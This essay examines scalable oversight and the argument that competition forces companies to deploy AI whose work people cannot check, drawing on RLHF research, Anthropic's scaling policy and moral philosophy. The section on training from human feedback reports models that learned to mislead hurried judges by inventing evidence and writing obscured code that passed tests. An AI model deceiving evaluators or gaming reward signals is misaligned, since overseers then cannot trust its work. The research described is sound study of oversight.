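# The argument that competition forces us to supervise superhuman AI

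## Why AI work that people cannot check is a problem

Researchers in scalable oversight, a branch of AI safety, look for ways to judge AI work that is too hard for people to judge alone, usually by giving the human judge an AI assistant. The field exists because developers train their models largely on human opinions about which outputs are good. That method fails for a superhuman system, which produces better output than experts on some task and whose output unaided humans cannot reliably judge. Some researchers conclude that nobody should build or use such systems. Others reply that competition and profit will lead to their use whatever any one developer decides, so people should learn to supervise them.

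By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had reported that AI wrote 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Developers also use their strongest models internally before the public can. The paper warns that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human reviewers long before any of it is too difficult for an expert to understand.

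### Training from human feedback

A language model starts out as a system that continues text. To make it follow instructions, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the basic method. People write examples of good responses, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. The model then produces several responses to the same request, and people rank these from best to worst. The developer uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would rate a response. Finally, the language model answers many requests, the reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use a reward model because people are too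 slow and too expensive to score every answer.

The recipe worked so well that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

But nothing in the procedure measures whether an answer is right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three scores. The first is true correctness, which the developer cares about but which takes careful experts without a time limit to establish. The second is the verdict of a person in a hurry, which the developer collects. The third is the reward model's estimate of that verdict, which the algorithm raises. If people regularly miss some kind of error, an answer with that error scores as well as a correct one, and an answer that hides its errors better scores higher still.

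Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, described a limit of human feedback in a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Human feedback trains a system to avoid mistakes that people would find, but developers also want it to avoid mistakes that people would miss. Leike expected this gap to widen as models improved and human raters did not, until the method failed.

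Wen and colleagues trained small models with RLHF, some to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. They had people judge outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The programming model was rewarded when its code passed the two simplest available tests, a stand-in for the human judges, who in a pilot study wrote between two and three simple tests each. After training, human approval rose by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. In one of the reading set-ups, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The question-answering models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence, and the programming model had learned to write code that was harder to read but still passed the judges' tests.

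These models had only 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The judges were limited more by time than by ability, since other people working without a time limit had already established the correct answers to the reading questions. So the failure can happen without a superhuman system if the judge does not check everything.

Mistaken approval may also do harm beyond the task being rated. Leike told Wiblin that a rater with a false belief in effect rewards the model for lying. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar case by fine-tuning the model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, then asking it unrelated questions. With the mathematics data, the share of misaligned answers (roughly, answers at odds with what a developer would want) rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers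 became more wrong. The fine-tuned model gave the wrong answers to open-ended questions but still assigned the true ones a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. This evidence bears only indirectly on RLHF, because the model imitated answers that the researchers supplied, whereas in RLHF raters score the model's own answers. The effect was also weakest for mild errors, which are presumably the ones raters miss most often.

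### A codebase with a hidden flaw

*Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk by Leike to other researchers, outlines the standard example of help with checking, which comes from software. An AI system writes an entire codebase that runs and passes its tests but contains a subtle flaw. Suppose one part of the code reads a list of numbers into a block of memory. Before storing each number, it should check a counter to see whether the block is full and needs enlarging, but it checks the wrong counter. Short lists cause no problem, but a long list runs past the end of the block and overwrites the memory next to it, which can crash the program or give an attacker a way in.

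A reviewer who reads the program from the top has little chance of noticing that one line uses the wrong counter, because the counter has a plausible name and the error could be anywhere in the program. A second AI system, the critic, reads the same code and reports the line, the correct counter and an input that triggers the crash. The reviewer can then confirm the flaw in a few minutes by comparing the two names and running the input.

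MapServer, an open-source program for publishing maps, had a flaw of this kind. It is listed in Anthropic's (2026) public record of security holes that its Claude models have found in open-source software. This record is also the largest available trial of the arrangement. Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for a very long time. One that Anthropic reported in April, in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old. By November 2, 2026 the models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376, about one in six, and confirmed 94.2% of those. Human review is the slowest step in the process.

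The 94.2% confirmation rate may describe only the strongest candidates. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), which uses the lower counts from May, relays a warning that the reviewed candidates were unlikely to be a random sample. The AI's severity ratings were also unreliable. Of 27 flaws with public identifiers, the AI's rating differed from the independent one for 14, and it was too high for 13 of those. Reviewers could confirm that a bug existed by reproducing it, but its severity depended on how people install and protect the software, and the source code shows little of that.

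### Scalable oversight and its main assumption

The critic in the codebase example is the simplest form of scalable oversight. Leike defined the term in a July 2023 interview with Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, as a collection of techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult tasks. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that the method must stay reliable even when the overseer could not reproduce the reasoning being assessed. Besides critics, researchers have proposed debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate other AI systems. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it too early to rank such methods for agents doing real work.

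Leike's talk describes how recursive reward modelling would work in levels. Level one is tasks that people can judge alone. An assistant trained on those tasks helps people judge level two, where Leike puts the codebase. An assistant trained on level two then helps with level three, and so on. The difficulty is knowing which level a task is on. A reviewer who guesses too low a level will trust an assistant on work that nobody could check when it was trained. Leike worried that the assistant might recognise such tasks better than the people supervising it.

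The scheme depends on Leike's claim that "evaluation is easier than generation". The support for it is mostly everyday experience. Spectators can tell who won a match they could never have played, and buyers can choose a good phone without being able to build one. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, adds that a sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. But Wei also gives counterexamples. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) makes the same point about falsehoods. Some are easy to spot because they break a rule of arithmetic or contradict a cited source, while others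 take as much expertise to spot as the right answer would have taken to produce.

The claim is therefore an assumption that the tasks people most need to supervise, such as writing secure software or doing safety research, are easier to check than to do. Leike explicitly made this assumption about alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He argued that if alignment research were not easier to check than to do, human researchers would be unable to recognise each other's good ideas either.

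The codebase example also supports the claim more than it first appears to. The reviewer in the example has to confirm that one particular flaw exists, but whoever runs the code wants to know that no serious flaw remains, and confirming and repairing a hundred bugs does not establish that. When the critic stops finding bugs, the reviewer can rely only on the critic's track record, which can mislead if the critic and the code's author share blind spots, for instance because they are copies of the same model. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats this as correlated error and shows how AI checking can keep the measured share of verified work steady while actual reliability falls.

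Reviewers can partly address this problem by sending back work they cannot check. If code is too tangled to judge, a reviewer can ask for plainer code, or for code with a proof that a machine can check. This helps when a plainer version exists, but otherwise the reviewer has to turn the work down.

### Supervise or refuse

The refusal position is that people should not build or use systems whose work they cannot check. The alternative is to learn to supervise them. At Leike's talk, an audience member raised a version of refusal, asking why developers don't build systems that only produce output at level two, where a person with an assistant can still judge it. Leike agreed that level two would go very far. In the Wiblin interview, Leike said that if capabilities became really powerful while alignment methods lagged behind, the leading labs should get together and perhaps slow down.

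Leike noted in 2023 that GPT-4 did not write complicated codebases, but expected later models to do so and predicted that "people will want to run that code".

Bodkin and colleagues propose a milder form of refusal that would apply to current AI work. Independent auditors would pick a piece of a company's AI research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help, much as in a thesis defence. If they could not, that work and any release that depended on it would stop until they could. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. However, the proposal exempts staff from explaining why a model behaves as it does beyond what the industry generally understands, so a company could pass every audit while building a system whose output nobody can judge.

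*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) aims to keep supervision possible by changing what people review. Reviewers would approve the decisions and contracts behind a program instead of reading every change to it. A contract states what a part of the program must do, and machines would check each change against the contracts and decisions, which are few and stable enough for people to read. This works only if the contracts cover what matters and the machines check the changes properly. In the codebase example, a contract that didn't mention long lists would let the wrong counter through.

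### Four decisions inside "deploying AI"

The codebase writer involves at least four decisions, which people who argue about refusal often treat as the single act of "deploying AI". A company decides whether to train a model that can write the codebase, whether to let its own engineers use it (internal use), and whether to offer it to outside customers (release). Then the company or a customer decides whether the model's changes go into running software without review. Strictly, deployment means putting a system to real work, so it covers internal use and release but not training. Giving up review is a further step, and a user can use the same model without taking it.

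Bodkin and colleagues point out that recent high-profile incidents involved models their developers had not yet released, so rules that apply only from public release miss the risks of automated AI research inside the companies.

It is harder to say what counts as delegation. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that, as of August 2026, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Formally, a person still reviews the work, but Bodkin and colleagues object that this definition does not require the person to understand the result, and they regard approval without comprehension as meaningless. Real review also removes part of what buyers of AI agents pay for, since the main selling point of agents is that they can work autonomously,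 as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes.

A company can refuse to do any of the four. If it refuses to train a model, it has nothing to use, sell or hand decisions to. If it refuses only to delegate without review, it can still train the model, use it every day and sell it, as long as someone able to judge the code the model writes reads that code before it runs.

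## The argument, premise by premise

Written out in steps, the reply to the refusal position is:

1. Companies will deploy superhuman systems whether or not any given actor abstains.
2. Superhuman systems that nobody supervises risk serious harm.
3. Work on supervision reduces that harm.
4. So people should work on supervision, and the question of whether to deploy such systems is idle.

*AI's safety reckoning* (2026), an editorial in the newspaper Financial Express, ends with a short version of the argument: the race may be impossible to stop, so making it safer is no longer optional.

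People who would refuse to build such systems accept premise 2, and it is their main reason for refusing. Premise 3 is less certain, partly because better supervision might encourage companies to deploy more. But most of the dispute is about premise 1 and how much follows from it.

### Two conclusions in one step

Step 4 contains two conclusions, and they need different support. The case for working on supervision is an ordinary bet. Let *p* be the probability that companies deploy superhuman systems, *H* the harm to expect if they do so without supervision, *r* the share of that harm that the work would remove, and *c* the cost of the work. As long as the work does not itself change *p*, it is worth doing when

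*p* × *r* × *H* > *c*

Suppose *H* is 1,000 units and *r* is 5%. If *p* is 95%, the work prevents 47.5 units of harm on average. If *p* is 30%, it prevents 15. Work that costs 10 units is worth doing in both cases, so Premise 1 is much stronger than this conclusion needs. Even someone who thinks companies will probably hold back can support the work.

The other conclusion requires comparing the total harm if a company deploys a system with the total harm if it doesn't. Asking whether to deploy is pointless only if the two are the same, and Premise 1 does not establish that. If the company abstains, others will still deploy something, but perhaps later or to fewer customers. Similarly, a town that expects car crashes whatever any single driver does has good reason to pay for ambulances, but the speed limit and how each person drives still matter.

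Who is using the argument also matters. A safety researcher with no say over releases can reasonably take deployment as given, much as a flood engineer takes rain as given. A company's directors are in a different position because they would partly be forecasting their own decision.

The Financial Express editorial draws only the first conclusion. It calls a global pause improbable, but it also wants governments to have outsiders test AI models, make companies report serious safety failures, and set a minimum standard for the strongest models. These rules would partly determine which systems companies may deploy and when, so the editorial treats that question as open.

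### The strongest case for refusal

David Scott Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, set out a careful version of the refusal position in January 2023, in a short post called *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight"*. Researchers often justify work on scalable oversight with the example of an "AI CEO", a system that would run a company and make decisions too complex for people to judge. Krueger argued that nobody should aim to build one, and that developers should instead align AI systems on simpler tasks that people feel competent to judge, unaided or with conventional tools.

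Krueger did not count AI systems trained to do highly interpretive work as conventional tools. This makes the proposal stricter than the one from the audience at Leike's talk, which would have let people rely on an AI assistant. In the codebase example, engineers could use the coding agent for changes they can judge by reading, testing and debugging. If they could not follow a change, a critic's approval would not be enough.

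The proposal leaves plenty of research to do. Krueger thought that even simple tasks would need more human judgments than people could supply, so systems would have to learn from fewer of them. Krueger also thought AI assistance could serve as an extra filter, with a developer deploying a system only if unaided judges and AI-assisted judges both found it safe. If unaided judges wrongly passed 20% of unsafe systems and assisted judges wrongly passed 10%, and their mistakes were independent, only 2% would get past both. But the developer would also lose every safe system that either group wrongly rejected.

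Krueger hoped for broad agreement among developers not to build more ambitious systems. A critic would have to show that developers could not reach such an agreement or could not keep it. It would not be enough to show that one company's abstention would change nothing.

Krueger's post describes scalable oversight research as mostly a way of making AI systems more capable, and as somewhat circular because it relies on an assistant that is already safe. But Krueger conceded that "If we don't, someone else will" might justify doing the research. In a replaceability argument like this one, an otherwise objectionable act becomes acceptable because somebody else would do it anyway. Premise 1 applies the same reasoning to deployment.

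Krueger urged extreme caution with such arguments, because "there will be tipping points where it suddenly ceases to apply". Near a tipping point, one person's refusal can change what everyone else regards as normal. For example, suppose ten developers are deciding whether to deploy a system, and the first is free to choose. The second will refuse if at least one other developer refuses, the third if at least two do, and so on up to the tenth, which will refuse if all nine others do. The other nine will therefore make the same choice as the first. If the first deploys, it can truthfully point out that all the others did too.

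The first developer could have prevented all ten from deploying, though an observer who saw them deploy might conclude that no single developer could have. But this result depends on the exact thresholds. If the second developer needs two refusals instead of one, the first developer's refusal has no effect on the others. Outsiders cannot see these thresholds, and the developers may not know their own. Krueger added that the tipping points differ between kinds of research and application, so a replaceability argument that holds for oversight research may fail for coding agents.

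The change of mood in the AI industry in September 2026 may be a real case of a replaceable person's resignation making a difference. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, says safety concerns went mainstream when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. According to Financial Express, Coxon alleged that the race against competitors was compromising safety standards. Anthropic could presumably replace him, so by a simple replaceability argument his resignation should have changed nothing. But shortly afterwards the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed a slower pace.

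The evidence that the resignation caused this is weak. Alberto also lists the summer's AI hacking incidents, which might have caused it by themselves. The effect was mostly on opinion, since Alberto reports that both the American president and the Chinese government rejected the slowdown at the time.

### Amodei on whether and how

The best-known reasoning of this kind from inside a company comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. At the end of November, Amodei (2026) looked back in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on an early worry about whether to work on AI at all. Amodei came to think that developers and governments can change the size of the risk, and that people who talked about building AI as a roll of the dice, with a fixed chance of disaster, were mistaken. The question was therefore "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how* we should do so". Because many actors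 can build powerful AI, Amodei argued, a great deal depends on how carefully each of them trains its models, tests them and guards them against misuse.

The words "not just" leave open whether to build AI, and Amodei goes on to answer that question. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe AI is possible. Only the first reason involves competition. The other two are reasons to want AI, and they would apply equally to a company with no rivals. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise makes sense only if Anthropic can stop, so Amodei cannot also hold that competition leaves the company no choice.

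Amodei (2026) comes closer to premise 1 in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which claims that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Humanity misses the benefits only if nobody else builds AI, while authoritarian powers gain control of it only if they build it. The second half of the claim is a replaceability argument, but it applies to democratic countries as a group, not to one company. If Anthropic alone stopped, its most likely replacement would be another American developer. Alberto considers China too far behind to threaten the lead of two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

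Amodei's strategy for Anthropic also conflicts with the idea that one company makes no difference. Amodei argues that by starting a "Race to the Top", Anthropic can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. For example, Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

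At least one rival has publicly followed Anthropic's lead. On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same that day. This is modest evidence, because OpenAI had already been discussing a slower pace for weeks, and letting in evaluators costs far less than keeping a profitable product off the market.

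But Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic can lead its rivals to accept evaluators, it can probably also lead them to release systems sooner. In that case, its own releases could do harm even if the rivals would have released something anyway.

### Likely, individually forced and collectively forced

Premise 1 can mean at least three things. Suppose a company ships a coding agent whose changes go straight into customers' running software without anyone reading them. Its directors explain that two rivals already sell such an agent.

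The weakest reading is that deployment was *likely*, meaning that an informed observer would have predicted it. That prediction might rest only on the directors' known desire for revenue. An action can be likely without being forced, just as someone who orders coffee every morning will very probably choose to order it tomorrow.

A claim about likelihood should also include a date. In December 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture debated how the leading developers would behave, and Conjecture published the exchange. Alfour expected a race to the bottom. Christiano expected worries about risk to delay development by three to six months if the warning signs were significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical bad scenario. Alfour agreed, and attributed much of the delay to OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind being concerned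 about risk and in the lead. An extra year is valuable to anyone working on supervision, even if deployment is eventually certain.

Deployment may instead have been *individually forced*, which can mean two things. The first is that the company could not have prevented the outcome. If the outcome is "unchecked coding agents are in use somewhere", this is true, because the rivals were already selling them. The second is that the company could not have afforded to abstain. This does not follow from what the rivals did, because a rich company might be unable to keep such agents off the market but still able to go without deploying one. To show that the company could not have afforded to abstain, the directors would need to know how many customers would leave, how long the company's money would last, and whether it could sell an agent that comes with human review.

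Finally, deployment may have been *collectively forced*, meaning that the three companies, their customers and governments could not have prevented it even by acting together. The directors' explanation counts against this. If they shipped because their rivals had, they would presumably have held back if their rivals had held back. If the rivals reasoned the same way, an agreement among the three would have kept all three products off the market. To establish that deployment was collectively forced, someone would have to show, for example, that a fourth company would have sold the same product, or that customers could have built it from an open-weight model, and that no regulator could have stopped them.

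Different practical conclusions depend on different readings:

| Conclusion | Reading it needs | Evidence in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers should work on supervising coding agents | Deployment is reasonably likely | Past behaviour and plans of the three companies |
| The company cannot keep unchecked agents off the market by abstaining | Individually forced (the outcome) | The rivals would go on selling whatever the company did |
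| Nobody can reasonably expect the company to abstain | Individually forced (the actor) | The company would fail, or nearly fail, without the product |
| Governments and companies need not consider stopping together | Collectively forced | Others would supply the product despite any agreement or law |

A writer can easily shift from one reading to another. Financial Express says that everyone may see the danger of moving too fast while nobody wants to slow down first, which describes individual forcing. It then calls a coordinated pause improbable, which is a forecast about what governments and companies will do, since they may well fail to agree even though they could. It closes by suggesting that the race may be impossible to stop, which is a claim about collective forcing.

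Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, rejects the collective reading outright: "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." Karpf accepts that technology tends to develop in whatever direction is profitable, but points out that regulation affects what is profitable. If a law made the company liable for damage from code that nobody had reviewed, the rivals' product would earn less and the company would have less reason to copy it. Deployment pressure is therefore partly a result of the law. But Karpf does not show that governments will pass such laws or that national laws would hold up against foreign competition, which is a serious gap because China had already rejected calls for a slowdown.

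The answer also depends on whether the single actor is a company or a country. One American law could bind all three companies in the example, but the United States would still be a single actor facing China. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the research group AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (2026) treats the collective claim as something to test. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Development would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland accepts that a determined rival could force a country to continue development, but does not accept that China is already known to be such a rival.

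### Whether a forecast about others is an excuse

Even if the directors are right that their rivals would have gone on selling unchecked agents, it is not obvious that this excuses them. Philosophers have discussed the same excuse for decades. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975; Polish translation 2003), Jonathan Glover considered a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else would take the job. Glover's first worry was that this reasoning would excuse too much, since there is always somebody else willing to work as a hired killer.

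Yet Glover found that people who judge acts by their consequences have trouble refuting the excuse. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for an ethics course, states Glover's position that an act that truly makes no difference is not wrong. Asking "what if everyone did that?" does little to refute the excuse, because a full description of the scientist's act is "taking the job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it". If everyone did that, the amount of weapons research would stay the same.

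Glover thought it more promising to look at all the consequences. A scientist who turns down the job can instead do useful work that the replacement might not have done. Refusing on principle may also influence colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. Similarly, a company that declines to sell an unchecked agent can have its engineers work on tools for reviewers, and can more credibly ask for a law that binds its rivals.

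Glover also described spirals, in which each person's choice makes the next person more likely to choose the same way, as when people sell a falling currency. Krueger's tipping points are much the same, and Glover too noted that nobody can tell exactly where a spiral begins. But such effects do not always determine whether a choice is justified. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might still be justified in taking the job.

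Sometimes people say that an act makes no difference when it makes a small one. In Glover's example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, each from a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later the bandits have developed moral scruples, so when they return, each takes a single bean from every bowl, too little for any villager to notice. Together they still empty the bowls, and the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm. He contrasted this with an election, where an extra vote for a candidate who is already winning does not change who wins.

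Much of the harm from unchecked coding agents resembles the harm in the beans example. Each additional agent a company sells puts more unread code, and so more flaws, into use, unless its customers would all have bought a rival's agent instead. "It will happen anyway" is misleading in such cases because the amount of harm is not fixed. Releasing an open-weight model is more like the election example, because once anybody can download the model, a second company that offers the same file adds very little.

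Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, went further than Glover and argued that some acts are wrong even when they make no difference. Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Each can say that the victim would have died anyway. It would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong, so Parfit proposed that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The people responsible are the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

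Suppose a bank would have bought a coding agent from any of the three companies, and each agent would have left the same security hole in the bank's software. If each company would have shipped regardless of what the others did, the responsible group is all three, and none can excuse itself by pointing to the other two. If the third company shipped only because the others had, the responsible group under Parfit's definition seems to be just those two, because if they had held back, the third would have too. So a follower has a better defence than a leader. But not all the companies in a race can be followers, and the third would need some evidence that it really would have waited.

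If the harm grows with each participant, the forecast that rivals will ship may even count against the company. Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause severe suffering. Under the principle Parfit used to condemn them, each acts wrongly if they all know these facts and believe that enough of the others will take part. On this view, knowing that the rivals will ship is part of what makes it wrong for the company to join them.

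The excuse does work in another of Parfit's cases. One man tricks a victim into drinking a poison that will soon cause a painful death. A second man can save another person's life, but only by doing something that kills the victim immediately and painlessly. Parfit thought the second man should do it, because the victim will soon die anyway and somebody else will live. A company that claims to make the market safer by joining it is claiming to be like the second man. The company in the example is not like him, because its rivals could still withdraw their agents or add human review, and its own agent is no safer than theirs.

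Not everyone accepts this appeal to groups. Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, objects that even if a group has a duty to act differently, it is unclear what follows for one member, especially when that member's individual duties point the other way. Kagan prefers to deny that individual acts in such cases make no difference. Parfit offers one way to do this, by counting small chances of large effects. Parfit took the chance that one vote decides an American presidential election to be about one in 100 million, in a country that then had 200 million people. If the better candidate would bring each of them an average benefit *b*, the expected benefit of voting is

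(1 / 100,000,000) × 200,000,000 × *b* = 2*b*

so voting is worthwhile if *b* is more than half its cost. There are only a few leading AI developers, so the chance that one refusal changes what the others do is surely much greater than one in 100 million, though nobody knows how much greater.

Some people would refuse regardless of the odds. Glover quotes Alexander Solzhenitsyn's view that a brave person does not help the lie come into the world, even if it comes anyway. Someone who holds this view can refuse without disputing premise 1. Glover was doubtful, because people who avoid doing wrong themselves may leave others to suffer as a result. Krueger's case for refusal does not depend on this view, because the refusal is meant to change what developers do.

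Parfit also thought that a person who picks the best option, given what everyone else is doing, may still have failed to do enough. They should have asked whether they belonged to a group that could have done better together and, if they could have persuaded the group, done so. For the company, this means approaching its rivals before it ships, or asking legislators for a rule that binds all three. Competition law may hinder talks between rivals, and The Indian Express reports that Amodei wants antitrust waivers for this reason, while Altman thinks companies can start without them. Refusals from the rivals and legislators would give the company some evidence for its forecast, which is only a guess if it never asks. What its rivals do may also depend on what it does.

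## Do AI companies give way to competition?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both put in writing what they might do if a rival took fewer precautions, and in 2026 OpenAI held back a model and paused work on others. Their conduct is the best available test of whether a developer is individually forced, meaning that it would lose too much if it kept abstaining. The test is imperfect because a company that has to proceed can give the same public reasons as one that wants to. It helps to ask what each company gave up, for how long, and whether it had yet faced the pressure it described.

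### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first framework of its kind from any company, and eleven others have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The policy's commitments were conditional on a model's AI Safety Level, a scale loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running on their own. Anthropic set out security measures to put in place before training a Level 3 model, and further measures to take before anyone, including its own staff, used it.

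Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. It planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods. The tests were meant to give a warning with a sixfold margin before the level of concern. If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, training would stop while staff checked whether the warning was genuine. If it was, training would resume only once the safeguards were in place.

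Anthropic wrote in a footnote that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for its own models to do so. The policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments. This might apply, for example, if a rogue state's reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

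According to Williams and Freund, the second version of the policy, from October 2024, widened the escape clause. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, so an ordinary commercial rival could now trigger the exception. If it lowered them, Anthropic would put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still opened by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

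Anthropic never had to pause under these rules. In May 2025 it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping people make chemical or biological weapons was low, so it switched on the Level 3 safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic (2026) reports that the policy led it to build better filters at a reasonable cost to the company. So the commitment changed Anthropic's behaviour in a case where the company could afford to comply.

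### What version 3.0 dropped

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped the promise to pause. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list includes keeping the Level 3 protections and publishing regular reports on the risks of its models. The second list is more demanding, and at some thresholds it calls for security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves from stealing a model. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

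Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem, in which each party acting alone gets a worse result than they could all get by acting together. It argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so the rewrite is evidence of what Anthropic expected competition to do.

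Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer claim that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. By the time longer studies finished, more powerful models were available. The political climate had also turned against regulation. And some of the safeguards that Anthropic expected to need later might be impossible for one company to build. In a report that Anthropic cited, the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

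That last reason does not by itself justify going ahead without a safeguard. If no company can build the safeguard, a developer with no competitors can't build it either, and under the 2023 policy Anthropic would have paused until it existed. Such a pause would be long and expensive, but only the argument about rivals explains why Anthropic should not pause anyway.

Version 3.0 still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. The promises cover "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that could dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence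 that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it can match them. Neither promise applies in a close race that includes a careless rival, which is the case Anthropic says it fears.

Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. According to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.1, of April 2, clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought fit. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, of July 8, goes a little further and says that the company would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no promise requires it. Anthropic had never given up the option of pausing, and these revisions do not restore the obligation.

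### A broken promise

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. Some said employees had told them that the policy bound the company in advance, and others said that people had made career decisions because of it. Anthropic's early statements support the critics. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a 2023 response to the British government, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the commitment to pause perhaps its most notable aspect. It also told the public that year that the policy implicitly required it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind.

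In Anthropic's defence, the 2023 policy said the company would update it and set out how, including board approval. But it also said most updates would probably be incremental, and replacing an obligation to pause with a freedom to pause is hard to call incremental. A promise that a company can rewrite is weak protection against competition, since the company is most likely to rewrite it when competition makes it hard to keep.

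Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, defended it. He thought unilateral commitments to pause had never been a good idea, and wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of making them. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years their models would cross thresholds requiring protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He did not think such a slowdown would be good for Anthropic or the world.

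Karnofsky also doubted that a lone pause would persuade anyone. He expected that in the political climate of early 2026, it would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and hire people. Some companies close behind would see it as an opportunity rather than a warning. Karnofsky allowed that a unilateral pause might be right in the future, but said that nobody could yet describe the circumstances well enough to commit to one.

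Karnofsky makes a serious argument against promising to pause, but he mostly argues that pausing would be unwise. He does not try to show that Anthropic would have gone out of business. He also relies on untested forecasts about rivals and governments. By September, several heads of leading AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, so at least the mood he relied on could change within months.

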